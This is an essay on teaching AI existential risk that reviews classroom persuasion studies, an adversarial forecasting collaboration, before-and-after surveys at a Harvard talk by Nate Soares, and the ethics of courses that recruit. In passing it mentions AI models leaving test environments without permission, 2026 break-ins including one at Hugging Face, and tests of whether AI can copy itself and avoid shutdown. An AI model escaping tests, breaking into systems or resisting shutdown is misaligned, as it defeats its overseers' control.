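The table covers purchases of at least $4.99. The small fall without the film was not statistically significant, but it just reached significance when the researchers included smaller purchases. They had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the class, so the comparison between film and no film is uncertain.

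Students bought less meat whether or not their assistant was a vegetarian. But students whose assistants said they were vegetarian ended up about half a point more critical of meat, on the seven-point scale, than students whose assistants said they were not. They were also more likely to pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day (31 against 20 per cent). The assistants chose what to reveal, so an experiment on disclosure is still missing, but the results suggest that a teacher's stated view may have some influence. Students whose assistants said they ate meat still moved towards Rachels's view.

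The effect may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Jalil and colleagues, in which economics students heard about meat's effects on health and the climate. The share of their meals that contained meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then returned to roughly its original level by the end of the academic year.

These studies show that a single reading and discussion can change what students say they believe, and perhaps what they do, when their opinions are not yet fixed. Many students' opinions about AI catastrophe probably aren't fixed either. But the researchers chose meat as the topic partly because philosophers who write about it mostly agree that people should eat less factory-farmed meat, which made it likely that any change would be in one direction. On an open question, a good discussion might move students in opposite directions, which the average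 would hide. The students also read only Rachels's article, and moved towards its view. Because no class read a good defence of eating meat, the experiments can't show how much of the change came from the strength of his argument and how much from its being the one assigned.

### Arguing one side, then the other

Structured academic controversy deals with that problem by making every student argue both sides. David Johnson and Roger Johnson, of the University of Minnesota, developed it, and Johnson, Johnson and Smith (2000) describe it in *Constructive Controversy*. The teacher divides the class into groups of four, and each group into two pairs. If the question were whether governments should pause development of the most advanced AI, the exercise would go as follows.

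1. One pair researches the case for a pause and the other the case against. Each prepares the most persuasive argument it can.
2. The pairs present their cases. Listeners take notes and ask about anything they don't understand.
3. The group argues freely. Students ask for evidence, attack the other pair's reasoning and defend their own.
4. The pairs swap sides, and each makes the best case for the position it has just been attacking.
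5. Everyone stops advocating. The group looks for a judgement that all four can accept and writes a report on it. Each student then takes a test on both positions.

Debates end after roughly the third step, usually with a judge picking a winner, so a student can do well without having to make the other side's case.

Johnson and colleagues combined the available studies in a meta-analysis and reported effect sizes, calculated as

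effect size = (average with controversy − average with the other method) ÷ standard deviation.

| Compared with | Achievement | Higher-level reasoning | Motivation to learn more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.40 | Over 1.3 | 0.45 |
| Groups that avoid disagreement | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Studying alone | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.40 means the average student in a controversy group would score higher than about 66 per cent of the students who debated, which would be a large gain from changing how a discussion is organised.

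The method may have smaller effects in practice than these studies suggest. The people who developed it also ran many of the studies and reviewed the results. Some of the alternatives it was compared with are weak. For example, few teachers would choose to have students suppress their disagreements and compromise quickly, so doing better than that shows little. And arguing both positions gives students practice for a test that covers both.

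The early studies were also small, and some of the students were young. In *Can conflict be constructive?*, Smith, Johnson and Johnson assigned 84 sixth-graders to controversy, agreement-seeking or individual study. In *Effects of controversy on learning in cooperative groups*, the same researchers had 36 engineering students spend five days discussing hazardous waste and five discussing energy. Achievement and attitudes were similar whether the groups argued or sought agreement, and the researchers took this as a sign that controversy does no harm. But with about 18 students in each condition, the study would probably have missed any effect, good or bad, much smaller than a standard deviation.

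Students who took part in a controversy learned the opposing position more accurately than students taught in other ways, and their attitudes changed more. Johnson and colleagues present the change in attitudes as a benefit because it goes with a more complex view of the issue. But a change in attitude is an improvement only if the new attitude fits the evidence better, which achievement tests don't measure.

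The choice of question also matters a lot. Johnson and colleagues write that any topic works if it has at least two identifiable sides. By that rule, students could spend a week building the best case that vaccines cause autism. The later handout *Academic Controversies* is stricter and asks for two "well-documented positions", but a teacher still needs to check that both are reasonable.

The fifth step also suits policy questions better than factual ones. Four students who disagree about a pause might invent a policy that meets most of their concerns. On a factual question, the truth may lie at one end of the group's range of views, and a group that settles on "AI is moderately likely to kill everyone" may only have averaged its members' views. A group should be free to report that it could not agree.

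### Mapping arguments

Argument mapping aims at a narrower skill. Students diagram an argument, putting each claim in its own box and drawing lines from reasons to the conclusions they support. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (2018), Simon Cullen and colleagues tested a Princeton seminar in which first-year students mapped difficult philosophical texts. The students improved on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test by about 0.7 standard deviations more than a comparison group. The seminar students had chosen the course, so selection may explain part of the difference. They also had a lot of practice and feedback that the other students didn't.

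The study measured skill at analysing arguments and did not try to change anyone's opinion, which makes mapping attractive for teaching an open question. Two students who mapped the case for AI catastrophe could discover that they agree about orthogonality and instrumental convergence and disagree only about whether developers would notice a dangerous system in time, although the map would not settle which of them was right.

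Students also need to notice evidence against their own position. *Learning by Arguing* describes a course in argument that worked both as nine sessions over five weeks and as six hours over two days. Of the methods the course tried, the most effective way to get students to address evidence that didn't fit their view was to prompt them to consider it. A teacher can add a prompt like that to almost any essay question.

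### Deliberative polling

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed deliberative polling to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue. Organisers survey a random sample of people and send them balanced briefing materials. They then bring the participants together, usually for a weekend, to talk in small groups with trained moderators and question experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants answer the survey again.

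For *America in One Room* in 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought together a random sample of about 500 American voters for a weekend. On many of the most divisive proposals, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together than people in a control group who stayed at home. So discussion doesn't have to drive people further apart, at least when it has good moderators and a mixed group of participants. The participants read, listened to experts and talked to strangers in the same weekend, so it is hard to say which of these changed their views. The random sample may have mattered most, and few reading groups on AI risk could copy it. Discussion among volunteers who already agree can make their views more extreme.

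### Answering objections

Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of two-sided messages found that mentioning an objection and answering it is slightly more persuasive than leaving it out, while mentioning it without answering it is slightly less persuasive. The average correlations were roughly 0.08 and −0.05, respectively.

Science teachers use a similar technique, the refutation text, which states a common misconception and explains why it is wrong. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) combined 44 comparisons with 3,869 participants and found that these texts improved learning by an average of 0.41 standard deviations. This is good reason to use them for settled questions. For example, if students think that AI models have never left a test environment without permission, the teacher should state that belief and explain why it is wrong.

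The same technique can be a problem when the question is open. A facilitator who raises every sceptical argument and immediately rebuts it will seem fairer than one who never mentions sceptics, and will probably persuade more people. The class hears both sides, but the sceptics' arguments are always followed by a rebuttal and never by a reply to it. To be nondirective, the facilitator would need to include the sceptics' replies and leave some objections unanswered, even though O'Keefe's results suggest that this makes the facilitator's own side less convincing.

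AI systems can now answer each person's particular objections. In an earlier experiment, a personal, evidence-based conversation with a chatbot durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that this works even when people think they are talking to a human, so the facts seem to matter more than who delivers them. Even stubborn beliefs can evidently respond to the right evidence. But the researchers could choose which way to push because the conspiracy theories were unfounded, whereas nobody knows which way a chatbot should push a student's P(doom).

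### Eight weeks of argument about AI

If good arguments settled the question of AI catastrophe, well-informed people should move closer together after weeks of studying each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, including safety researchers. For eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and look for a "crux", a question whose answer would change their minds.

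| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even this overstates the arguments' effect. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one other corrected a typing error.

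Lack of effort doesn't explain this result. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics also had extra reading on the case for concern, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. If anything, the worried side had more opportunity to persuade.

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the explanation either. At the end, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed one gap. The worried group's list of its own arguments began with the claim that *avoiding* extinction would require many things to go right, but the sceptics left this claim out when they listed the worried group's arguments. The omission is serious because the claim is the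 natural reply to the sceptics' favourite argument, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Some participants also felt that the other side had misunderstood them.

### Why didn't they agree?

Rosenberg and colleagues looked first for disagreements about the near future. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by about 5 per cent, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

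Part of the reason is arithmetic. People who expect new evidence to raise their estimate should raise it already, so the estimate they have now should equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later. If a sceptic's estimate is 0.1 per cent and there is a probability *q* that it will rise to at least 1 per cent, then

0.1% ≥ *q* × 1%, so *q* ≤ 10%.

A consistent sceptic must therefore think it unlikely that anything will change their mind much. A sceptic can think this and still be open to evidence. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views, although theoretical arguments mostly had not. It would be interesting to know whether the break-ins of 2026 did so for any of them.

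The groups were closer on the distant future. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group a 40 per cent chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about timing. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

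The deepest disagreements were about starting assumptions rather than AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Neither starting point is silly, and eight weeks of evidence about AI models doesn't bear very directly on either. Participants also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. The researchers think this is probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal new information, but it could also be conformity.

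One reader of the results suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record counts against the prediction. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that a long argument is probably bad if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. The second reader has a point, but the sceptics' records are less decisive here than they seem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 predictions from the 2022 tournament that had come due by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts had done about equally well, so their short-term accuracy gives no reason to prefer either group.

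The deadlock doesn't show that students' views can't change, because the institute chose participants for their strong disagreement. The sceptics had finished the 2022 tournament with estimates below 1 per cent, so the group no longer included anyone the arguments easily persuaded. Researchers who work with an opponent on a joint study seem more flexible. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of those asked whether they or their opponent had changed their beliefs said yes, 24 per cent said no, and 41 per cent gave more complicated answers. But they were often working on questions that an experiment could help to answer, unlike the question of human extinction. Most students meet the arguments before they have a forecast to defend, so they are probably more like the Riverside undergraduates. Separate evidence covers how audiences and students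 respond to teaching about AI risk itself.

### Which methods change which outcomes?

| Method | Belief | Confidence | Understanding of the other side | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article and a discussion | Moved towards the article on meat, but not on charity | Not measured separately | Not measured | Less meat bought |
| Structured academic controversy | Changed more than with other methods | Should fall during the exercise, in theory | Improved | More voluntary study |
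| Argument mapping | Not the aim | Not the aim | Better analysis of arguments | Not the aim |
| Deliberative polling | Political opponents often moved closer | Little evidence | Participants hear and question both sides | Little evidence |
| Answering objections | Moved slightly towards the message | Little evidence | Depends on how fairly the message states them | Little evidence |
| Eight weeks with opponents on AI | Hardly moved | Not reported | Good | Not measured |

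Several methods are promising for helping students understand a dispute, and structured controversy has the most direct evidence. One persuasive article and a friendly discussion will probably work better for getting students to adopt a conclusion, which is a good reason to be careful with that format when the question is open. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants understood each other well and still disagreed, so students may have learned a great deal even if their estimates don't change.

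Belief and behaviour are less closely connected than people might expect. In the first Riverside study, the correlation between students' belief that factory-farmed meat is unethical and the share of their purchases that contained meat was only −0.13. In the follow-up, students who said they would eat little or no factory-farmed meat for a month still had meat in 17 per cent of their purchases, compared with 26 per cent for everyone else. An alignment course might likewise raise students' P(doom) without changing their careers, and a student might change career because of friends made on the course even if their P(doom) stayed the same.

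There is the least evidence about whether teaching changes students' confidence, though on an open question confidence may be what most needs to change. Johnson and colleagues theorise that hearing a good opposing case makes students less certain, and that this uncertainty makes them curious. The Riverside questionnaires could not have tested this, because a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" mixes what people believe with how sure they are. A teacher can easily separate the two by asking for a probability as a best estimate, along with the lowest and highest figures the student would consider reasonable. A student who goes from "20 per cent, and certainly between 15 and 25" to "20 per cent, but it could be 2 or 60" has changed their mind in an important way, but a survey that asked only for P(doom) would record no change.

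## How do views of AI risk change after a course or a talk?

Few people have measured how teaching about AI risk affects people's views, and most of those who tried surveyed people only once, at the end. The best-documented exception is a survey taken at an event of about an hour at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated. Soares and Kestin polled the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

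### An hour at Harvard

Soares talked for 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues and people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13. One of Kestin's objections was that language models are trained on human writing, so they may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

The main poll question was the AI Impacts survey's question about extinction or disempowerment, with the added assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints.

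About 180 people came, and 89 of them gave answers that could be matched across both polls. Of these, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 per cent, mostly because the answer ranges were so wide that a few people near the middle moving up one range would raise it by 20 points. The share of people who put the risk at 40 per cent or more rose only from 57 to 65 per cent.

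| Had heard about the topic before | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all. Newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group.

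None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to appreciate the objections. That is possible, but two people are too few to support it, since both would move down one time in four if each change of mind were a coin toss. The experts had probably heard Soares's arguments before, which would explain why most of them didn't move.

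People answered the poll's question about their prior knowledge of the topic only after the event. Someone who had just learned a lot might decide they had known very little, which would make newcomers seem more persuadable than they were. Asking people as they arrived would have avoided this.

Kestin and Soares calculate that the changes are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move up than if they were equally likely to move either way. The rise was almost certainly not chance, but the calculation doesn't show what caused it. They also found that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, and took this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. The correlation was weak (0.29), and a charming speaker with bad arguments could also have produced it. The newcomers became more confident after spending an hour on a question that divides experts, which isn't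 obviously a good thing.

The study had no control group. Little else is likely to have changed people's minds about AI during that hour, but a control group could have shown how far people move just because they are asked the same question twice. A second audience could also have heard a sceptic present a book with the same moderator, and might have moved down as easily as this one moved up. Nobody polled the audience again later, so we don't know how long the change lasted.

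Soares gave the talk and also helped to analyse the test of it. The paper discloses this and acknowledges most of its weaknesses, but its interpretation would be easier to trust if a sceptic had been a co-author.

In a Toronto debate three years earlier, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. According to Munk Debates (2023), which organised the event, only 3 per cent of the audience changed their opinions, and the majority still favoured the motion at the end. A yes-or-no vote doesn't record a change in someone's estimate from 70 to 60 per cent, so the two events are hard to compare. Still, the debate is a reason to doubt that every lively event on the subject will raise people's estimates.

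### Who comes, and who takes the class

Before Soares's talk, 93 per cent of the matched audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same statement. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found that about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in spring 2024. Only four of the 89 people at the talk were undergraduates, so the two Harvard results don't conflict. Most of the gap is probably a selection effect, because people who choose to attend an evening talk predicting human extinction are not representative of students or voters in general.

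The undergraduate survey is now mainly of historical interest, since the most advanced models its respondents knew were GPT-4 and Claude 3. Asked for their biggest concerns about AI, respondents gave 44 answers about job loss and nine about extinction.

The survey by Hirabayashi and colleagues is still a useful example of how selection can mislead. The 98 students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely than the other 175 to agree that extinction risk should be a global priority, a statistically significant difference. The survey can't show whether the classes caused this, because it asked everyone only once and students who already expected AI to become very powerful had more reason to enrol. Computer science students were also more likely to answer the survey, which introduced a second selection effect.

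Comparing the same people before and after a course partly solves this problem, because each student's starting view is on record. But people who sign up for a course may be more likely than others to find its arguments convincing, so a change among volunteers doesn't reliably predict what would happen in a required class.

### Randomised tests of messages

Researchers can address selection bias by randomly assigning what people read. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the largest such test on AI risk. It reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

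The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The change is small, but people saw only five headlines. A ten-point version of the same question produced a weaker result, which was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

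The experiments mainly tested the critics' complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms somewhat lower, but the third experiment did not replicate this. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. A teacher can therefore spend a session on catastrophe without much fear that students will stop caring about bias or fraud, though the experiments don't show what happens when a course spends eight weeks on it.

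Longer readings affect some views more clearly than others. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Most of their 815 participants read neutral articles that came in two versions, one with phrases such as "how they think" and one without, and the wording made little difference. They also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms.

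After reading it, these people became more negative about AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they had not. The readers also lost some confidence that testing can make AI safe, and the corresponding ratio for that change was about 37. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is the claim closest to the subject of an alignment course.

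The finding about society is the firmest of these, because Hou and colleagues asked the same question about it before and after. For safety testing and loss of control, they asked different questions before and after, and everyone got them in the same order. If the later questions about testing invited more pessimistic answers, people would seem to have become more pessimistic even if nobody had changed their mind. A course that writes a new quiz for the last week has the same problem. It can avoid this by giving each version of the quiz to half the class at the start and swapping them at the end.

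Experts are harder to persuade, or at least nobody has persuaded them with a short reading. Field gave each expert one of four texts at random: Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. The readings made no measurable difference, but only 87 people continued past them, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only large differences between the texts. Some experts also disliked what they read, including one who complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

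Campaigners have also tested messages, but to find out which warnings would get Americans to sign a petition or contact a politician. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 people sets of four messages from a pool of 18 and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

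Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is a poor theme for engaging the public. Their test supports this only in a narrow sense, because a forced choice always puts some theme last, and a person may fully believe one message but find another more moving. They also ran the test in October 2025, well before the Anthropic resignation put extinction in the news. Even if their conclusion holds, a teacher who chose topics by how well they mobilise people would be campaigning.

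### What courses report

Courses rarely measure students' beliefs about AI risk. Tan and colleagues describe a seven-week course in Tokyo that ended with an anonymous questionnaire about how much students thought they had learned and how satisfied they were. Of the 19 who answered, 16 said they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of reasoning about ethics and safety. None of the rating questions was about how dangerous AI is.

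BlueDot Impact has far more participants and keeps more records. Its *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* explains that staff can't easily measure whether graduates do any good, so they look at substitutes such as attendance, ratings of the readings, and how well participants feel they understand the material. These measures are sensible for running a course, but a course with a one-sided reading list could score well on all of them. Neither BlueDot nor the student groups seem to have published participants' estimates of the risk before and after a course. They could collect these estimates by adding a question to the application form and another to the final survey.

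Boaz Barak's class at Harvard did ask students about their beliefs, but only at the end. In the course evaluation (Harvard, 2025), 44 of the 65 students responded, and about a dozen of them answered a question about whether the course had changed their views on AI or AI safety. Their answers varied. One now thought AI safety was "the world's most important problem" and wanted to work on it. Another took some misalignment risks more seriously but still expected AI to behave like a normal technology in the near future. A third had never believed that AI would soon rise up and kill everyone, and felt that the course had confirmed that view.

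The course seems to have changed students' plans more than their opinions. Of the 32 students who answered a question about their future studies or job, 18 said the course had affected their plans very much or quite a bit.

One student complained that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel" and left too little time to question the guest speakers. The student added that nearly every session was posted on YouTube, which can discourage controversial discussion. Most classmates seem to have disagreed, since 27 of the 29 who answered said they felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. But 36 students did not answer, and those who were afraid to speak up might well be among them. The concern about YouTube is reasonable either way, and a lecturer can address it by recording the lecture but not the discussion.

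Students at an American public university reacted very differently in 2026. They did readings on AI risk, heard lectures on it and built software with an AI agent in global politics courses taught by an instructor who writes online as dvd. Afterwards most still thought "rogue" AI was science fiction, and some suspected companies of promoting the idea to avoid blame for defective products. But many expected AI to take the jobs they were hoping for, and some raised their hands when asked if they thought they would personally starve as a result.

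Students in a summer class mainly argued that AI wants nothing and only responds to prompts. When dvd described the break-in at Hugging Face to them, they generally thought that OpenAI had told a model to hack and the model had done so. They also thought that a very capable system would understand what people meant by an instruction, so it would never dismantle anyone to make paperclips.

This last reply does not address the worry that a badly trained system might understand what people want and still pursue something else. A student's estimate of the risk would not show whether the student had understood this worry and rejected it or had never taken it in.

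The account is dvd's summary of written work and of discussions in which the keenest students presumably spoke most, and dvd warns that the course's focus on geopolitics probably influenced the students. Another instructor replied that some students had found the arguments for existential risk convincing, though many were sceptical. Neither teacher had a survey from the first day. Even so, the contrast with the Harvard audience suggests that people who take a course for credit can hear the arguments for catastrophic risk and remain unconvinced, and that teachers who mostly meet volunteers may never see this.

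### Missing answers and polite ones

Dropout distorts results when the people who leave differ from those who stay. At the Harvard talk, 40 people answered the first poll but could not be matched to the second. Some may have had a train to catch, and others may have been annoyed. The 89 matched people rose by an average of 6.4 points, so the average change among the missing 40 would have to be

−(89 × 6.4) ÷ 40 ≈ −14 points

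to cancel the rise completely. That is unlikely, since only six of the 89 people who stayed moved down at all. If the missing people didn't change their minds, the average rise across all 129 would be about 4.4 points. So dropout might account for part of the result but probably not all of it.

The same reasoning casts more doubt on the Tokyo questionnaire. Of the 19 students who responded, 16 were satisfied, or 84 per cent, but another 16 of the 35 students didn't respond. If none of them were satisfied, the true figure is 46 per cent, and if all of them were, it is 91 per cent. The truth is probably in between, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied students may have been more likely to respond. This calculation matters even more for an eight-week reading group, because sceptics can leave.

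Students may also give the answer they think the teacher wants. For example, dvd describes students who were unimpressed that computers had beaten people at chess decades ago, and who accepted the distinction between narrow and general intelligence because "the guy who grades the exam says so". Anonymous polls help, but someone who has just enjoyed a talk may still want to be agreeable. In a field-building course, participants who hope for a fellowship may not trust a promise of anonymity in a group of eight.

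A later follow-up is a good way to test whether people were persuaded or were only being polite. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments in which chatbots and people tried to persuade participants. At a later follow-up, the chatbots kept only 14 per cent of their original effect, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. It also checks whether dropout could explain the chatbots' advantage, by giving more weight to the kinds of people who tended to leave and by calculating bounds like the ones above. If changes in opinion about AI risk fade at a similar rate, the 6-point rise at Harvard would soon be less than one point. They may last longer after a course, which gives people weeks to rehearse the arguments and friends who agree with them.

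### A better study

An admissions lottery could show whether a popular course changes people's estimates of AI risk, as well as whether it makes them stubborn. Suppose 600 suitable people apply, and all fill in a survey before they know whether they have a place. The organisers then draw lots, and half take the course this term while half wait for the next one. Everyone answers the survey again when the first group finishes, and once more just before the second group starts. Because the draw decides who waits, the two groups should begin with similar views and enthusiasm. News about AI also reaches both groups.

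The number of people needed depends on the size of the change the organisers want to detect and on how much people's estimates vary. For a 6-point difference, with a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and the usual 5 per cent significance level,

people in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 6² ≈ 272.

So the study needs about 270 people in each group, or 540 altogether. If 30 per cent of participants never answer the final survey, it has to start with about 390 in each group.

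Adjusting for people's answers to the first survey can reduce the number of participants needed. If early and late answers have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment removes about half of the variation, and roughly 140 people in each group being compared would be enough before allowing for dropout. Discussion groups raise the number again, because eight people who meet every week influence one another, so their answers provide less information than those of eight independent people. A single student society could not run a study this large, but ten societies using the same curriculum could pool their applicants, and BlueDot could probably run one alone.

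The organisers should compare everyone offered a place, including people who quit in the second week, with everyone on the waiting list. Comparing only those who finished would reintroduce selection bias. They should also report how many people's estimates rose and how many fell, since an average can hide opposite changes. In the survey, they should ask students for a range around each estimate, test whether students can state the other side's case, and ask what students think most AI researchers believe.

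To measure the wish to please, the organisers could randomly choose half of the course group and half of the waiting list to send their answers to the facilitator, and have the rest send theirs to an outside researcher who has no say over fellowships. If people in the course group give higher risk estimates to the facilitator than to the researcher, and people on the waiting list don't, some of the apparent change comes from wanting to please the facilitator.

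Comparing a course with a waiting list measures the effect of the whole course, so it can't separate the effect of the readings from that of the facilitator or new friends. A teacher choosing a syllabus would learn more from a trial that randomly assigned applicants to two versions of the same course, one with the usual readings and one with additional readings chosen by an informed sceptic. The difference between the two versions would probably be smaller than the difference between a course and no course, and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 1,090 people in each group.

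Any study of applicants also provides evidence only about people who apply. To learn about everyone else, a university could add a unit on AI risk to a large required course and randomly choose which discussion sections take it first.

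## May a course urge students to act on the risk?

The organisers of many alignment courses hope that some students will go on to work on the problem. A teacher who says that AI could kill everyone, and then adds "so you should work on AI safety", has moved from a claim about the world to a claim about how students should live. A student can accept the first claim and reject the second because they have children to support, would be bad at the work, or doubt that anyone knows how to reduce the risk.

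### Voting and other requests

Teachers already urge students to take some kinds of action. McAvoy reports that teachers in the study with Hess often tried to convince students that voting is an important civic duty, though American law doesn't require it. The political theorist Amy Gutmann, whom McAvoy follows, argues that a democracy may use its schools to preserve itself, which could justify this. But Gutmann adds that no group may use schools to stop people from reasoning about rival ideas of how to live and what makes a good society.

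Urging students to vote stays within that limit because it doesn't tell them whom to vote for. Voting is also quick, and someone who regrets it can choose not to next time. But Hand considers the arguments for a duty to vote inconclusive, so by his criterion teachers should not urge students to vote.

A field-building course that urges students to act has a better chance of changing what they do than a civics class, because it can offer introductions, grants and new friends along with its encouragement. A researcher told Education Week (2020) that American students who took more civics classes in high school were no more likely to vote later, in year groups going back to 1950. That finding concerns the number of classes students took, not how hard their teachers pushed them to vote. Urging students to act may seem harmless partly because it appears to have so little effect.

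Urging students to tell their representatives what they think about AI would be the nearest equivalent to urging them to vote, because a student who thinks the risk is exaggerated could write to oppose regulation. Asking students to march for a pause in AI development is more like telling them which candidate to support. Other requests depend on further beliefs, as the table shows.

| Action | What a student must believe, besides that the risk is real | Cost if they are wrong |
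|---|---|---|
| Writing to a representative | Citizens should have a say about AI | An hour |
| Giving to an AI safety charity | The charity reduces the risk and does more good than others would | The money |
| Protesting for a pause | A pause would help, and protests make one more likely | Time, and perhaps some reputation |
| Moving into AI safety work | The work helps, and the student would add something that other applicants would not | Months or years, and another career |
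| Leaving university to do it | All of that, and the work can't wait until graduation | Possibly a degree |

A student who puts the risk at 20 per cent may have good reason to do only the first of these. A teacher who spends seven weeks on the danger and the eighth on job applications has probably given little argument for the beliefs in the middle column.

### Courses that recruit

BlueDot Impact openly tells prospective students, on its page *Technical AI Safety*, that it offers "a talent pipeline, not just a course". Staff look for promising participants during the course, introduce them to hiring managers and give some of them grants. In *Startup studio*, BlueDot staff write that about 2,000 people work full-time on AI safety and that the number needs to reach 100,000 by 2030 "to prevent worst-case scenarios". A November 2026 post on BlueDot's blog is titled "Don't just get a job, solve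 the problem".

At its founding, BlueDot Impact promised that participants would engage "deeply and critically" with the literature. The 2022 version of its alignment course aimed to teach people about alignment, motivate them to work in the field, and help them find ways to contribute. An undecided student could benefit from the first and third aims, but motivating people to work in the field is advocacy, because it assumes that doing so is the right choice.

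The organisers wanted a course for practical reasons. Around 2020, a newcomer to alignment had to read through years of forum posts or ask busy researchers for a call. In reading groups, beginners couldn't follow the discussion and experienced members got bored of explaining the same ideas. A shared curriculum gave people a common framework, so they could understand and criticise one another's work. It also helped organisations find people worth hiring. Any young field needs something like this, but a common framework also spreads its assumptions, and people who reject them may never apply.

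McAvoy gives the example of a teacher who arrives at school in October 2016 wearing a Hillary Clinton campaign button. If her colleagues wear a variety of buttons, hers is one message among many, but if every teacher wears the same one, the school appears to have picked a side. Similarly, the facilitator, guest speakers, former participants and funder of a field-building course may all recommend the same career, and a participant can feel that it is the expected choice even if none of them pushes hard.

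Courses that are less open about their purpose are harder to defend. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative's *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* (2022) announced eight weeks of reading that would not be "explicitly associated with any particular philosophy". The final week covered next steps, including careers. A commenter thought almost all the material came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. The commenter asked whether the course was an even-handed introduction or a way to recruit.

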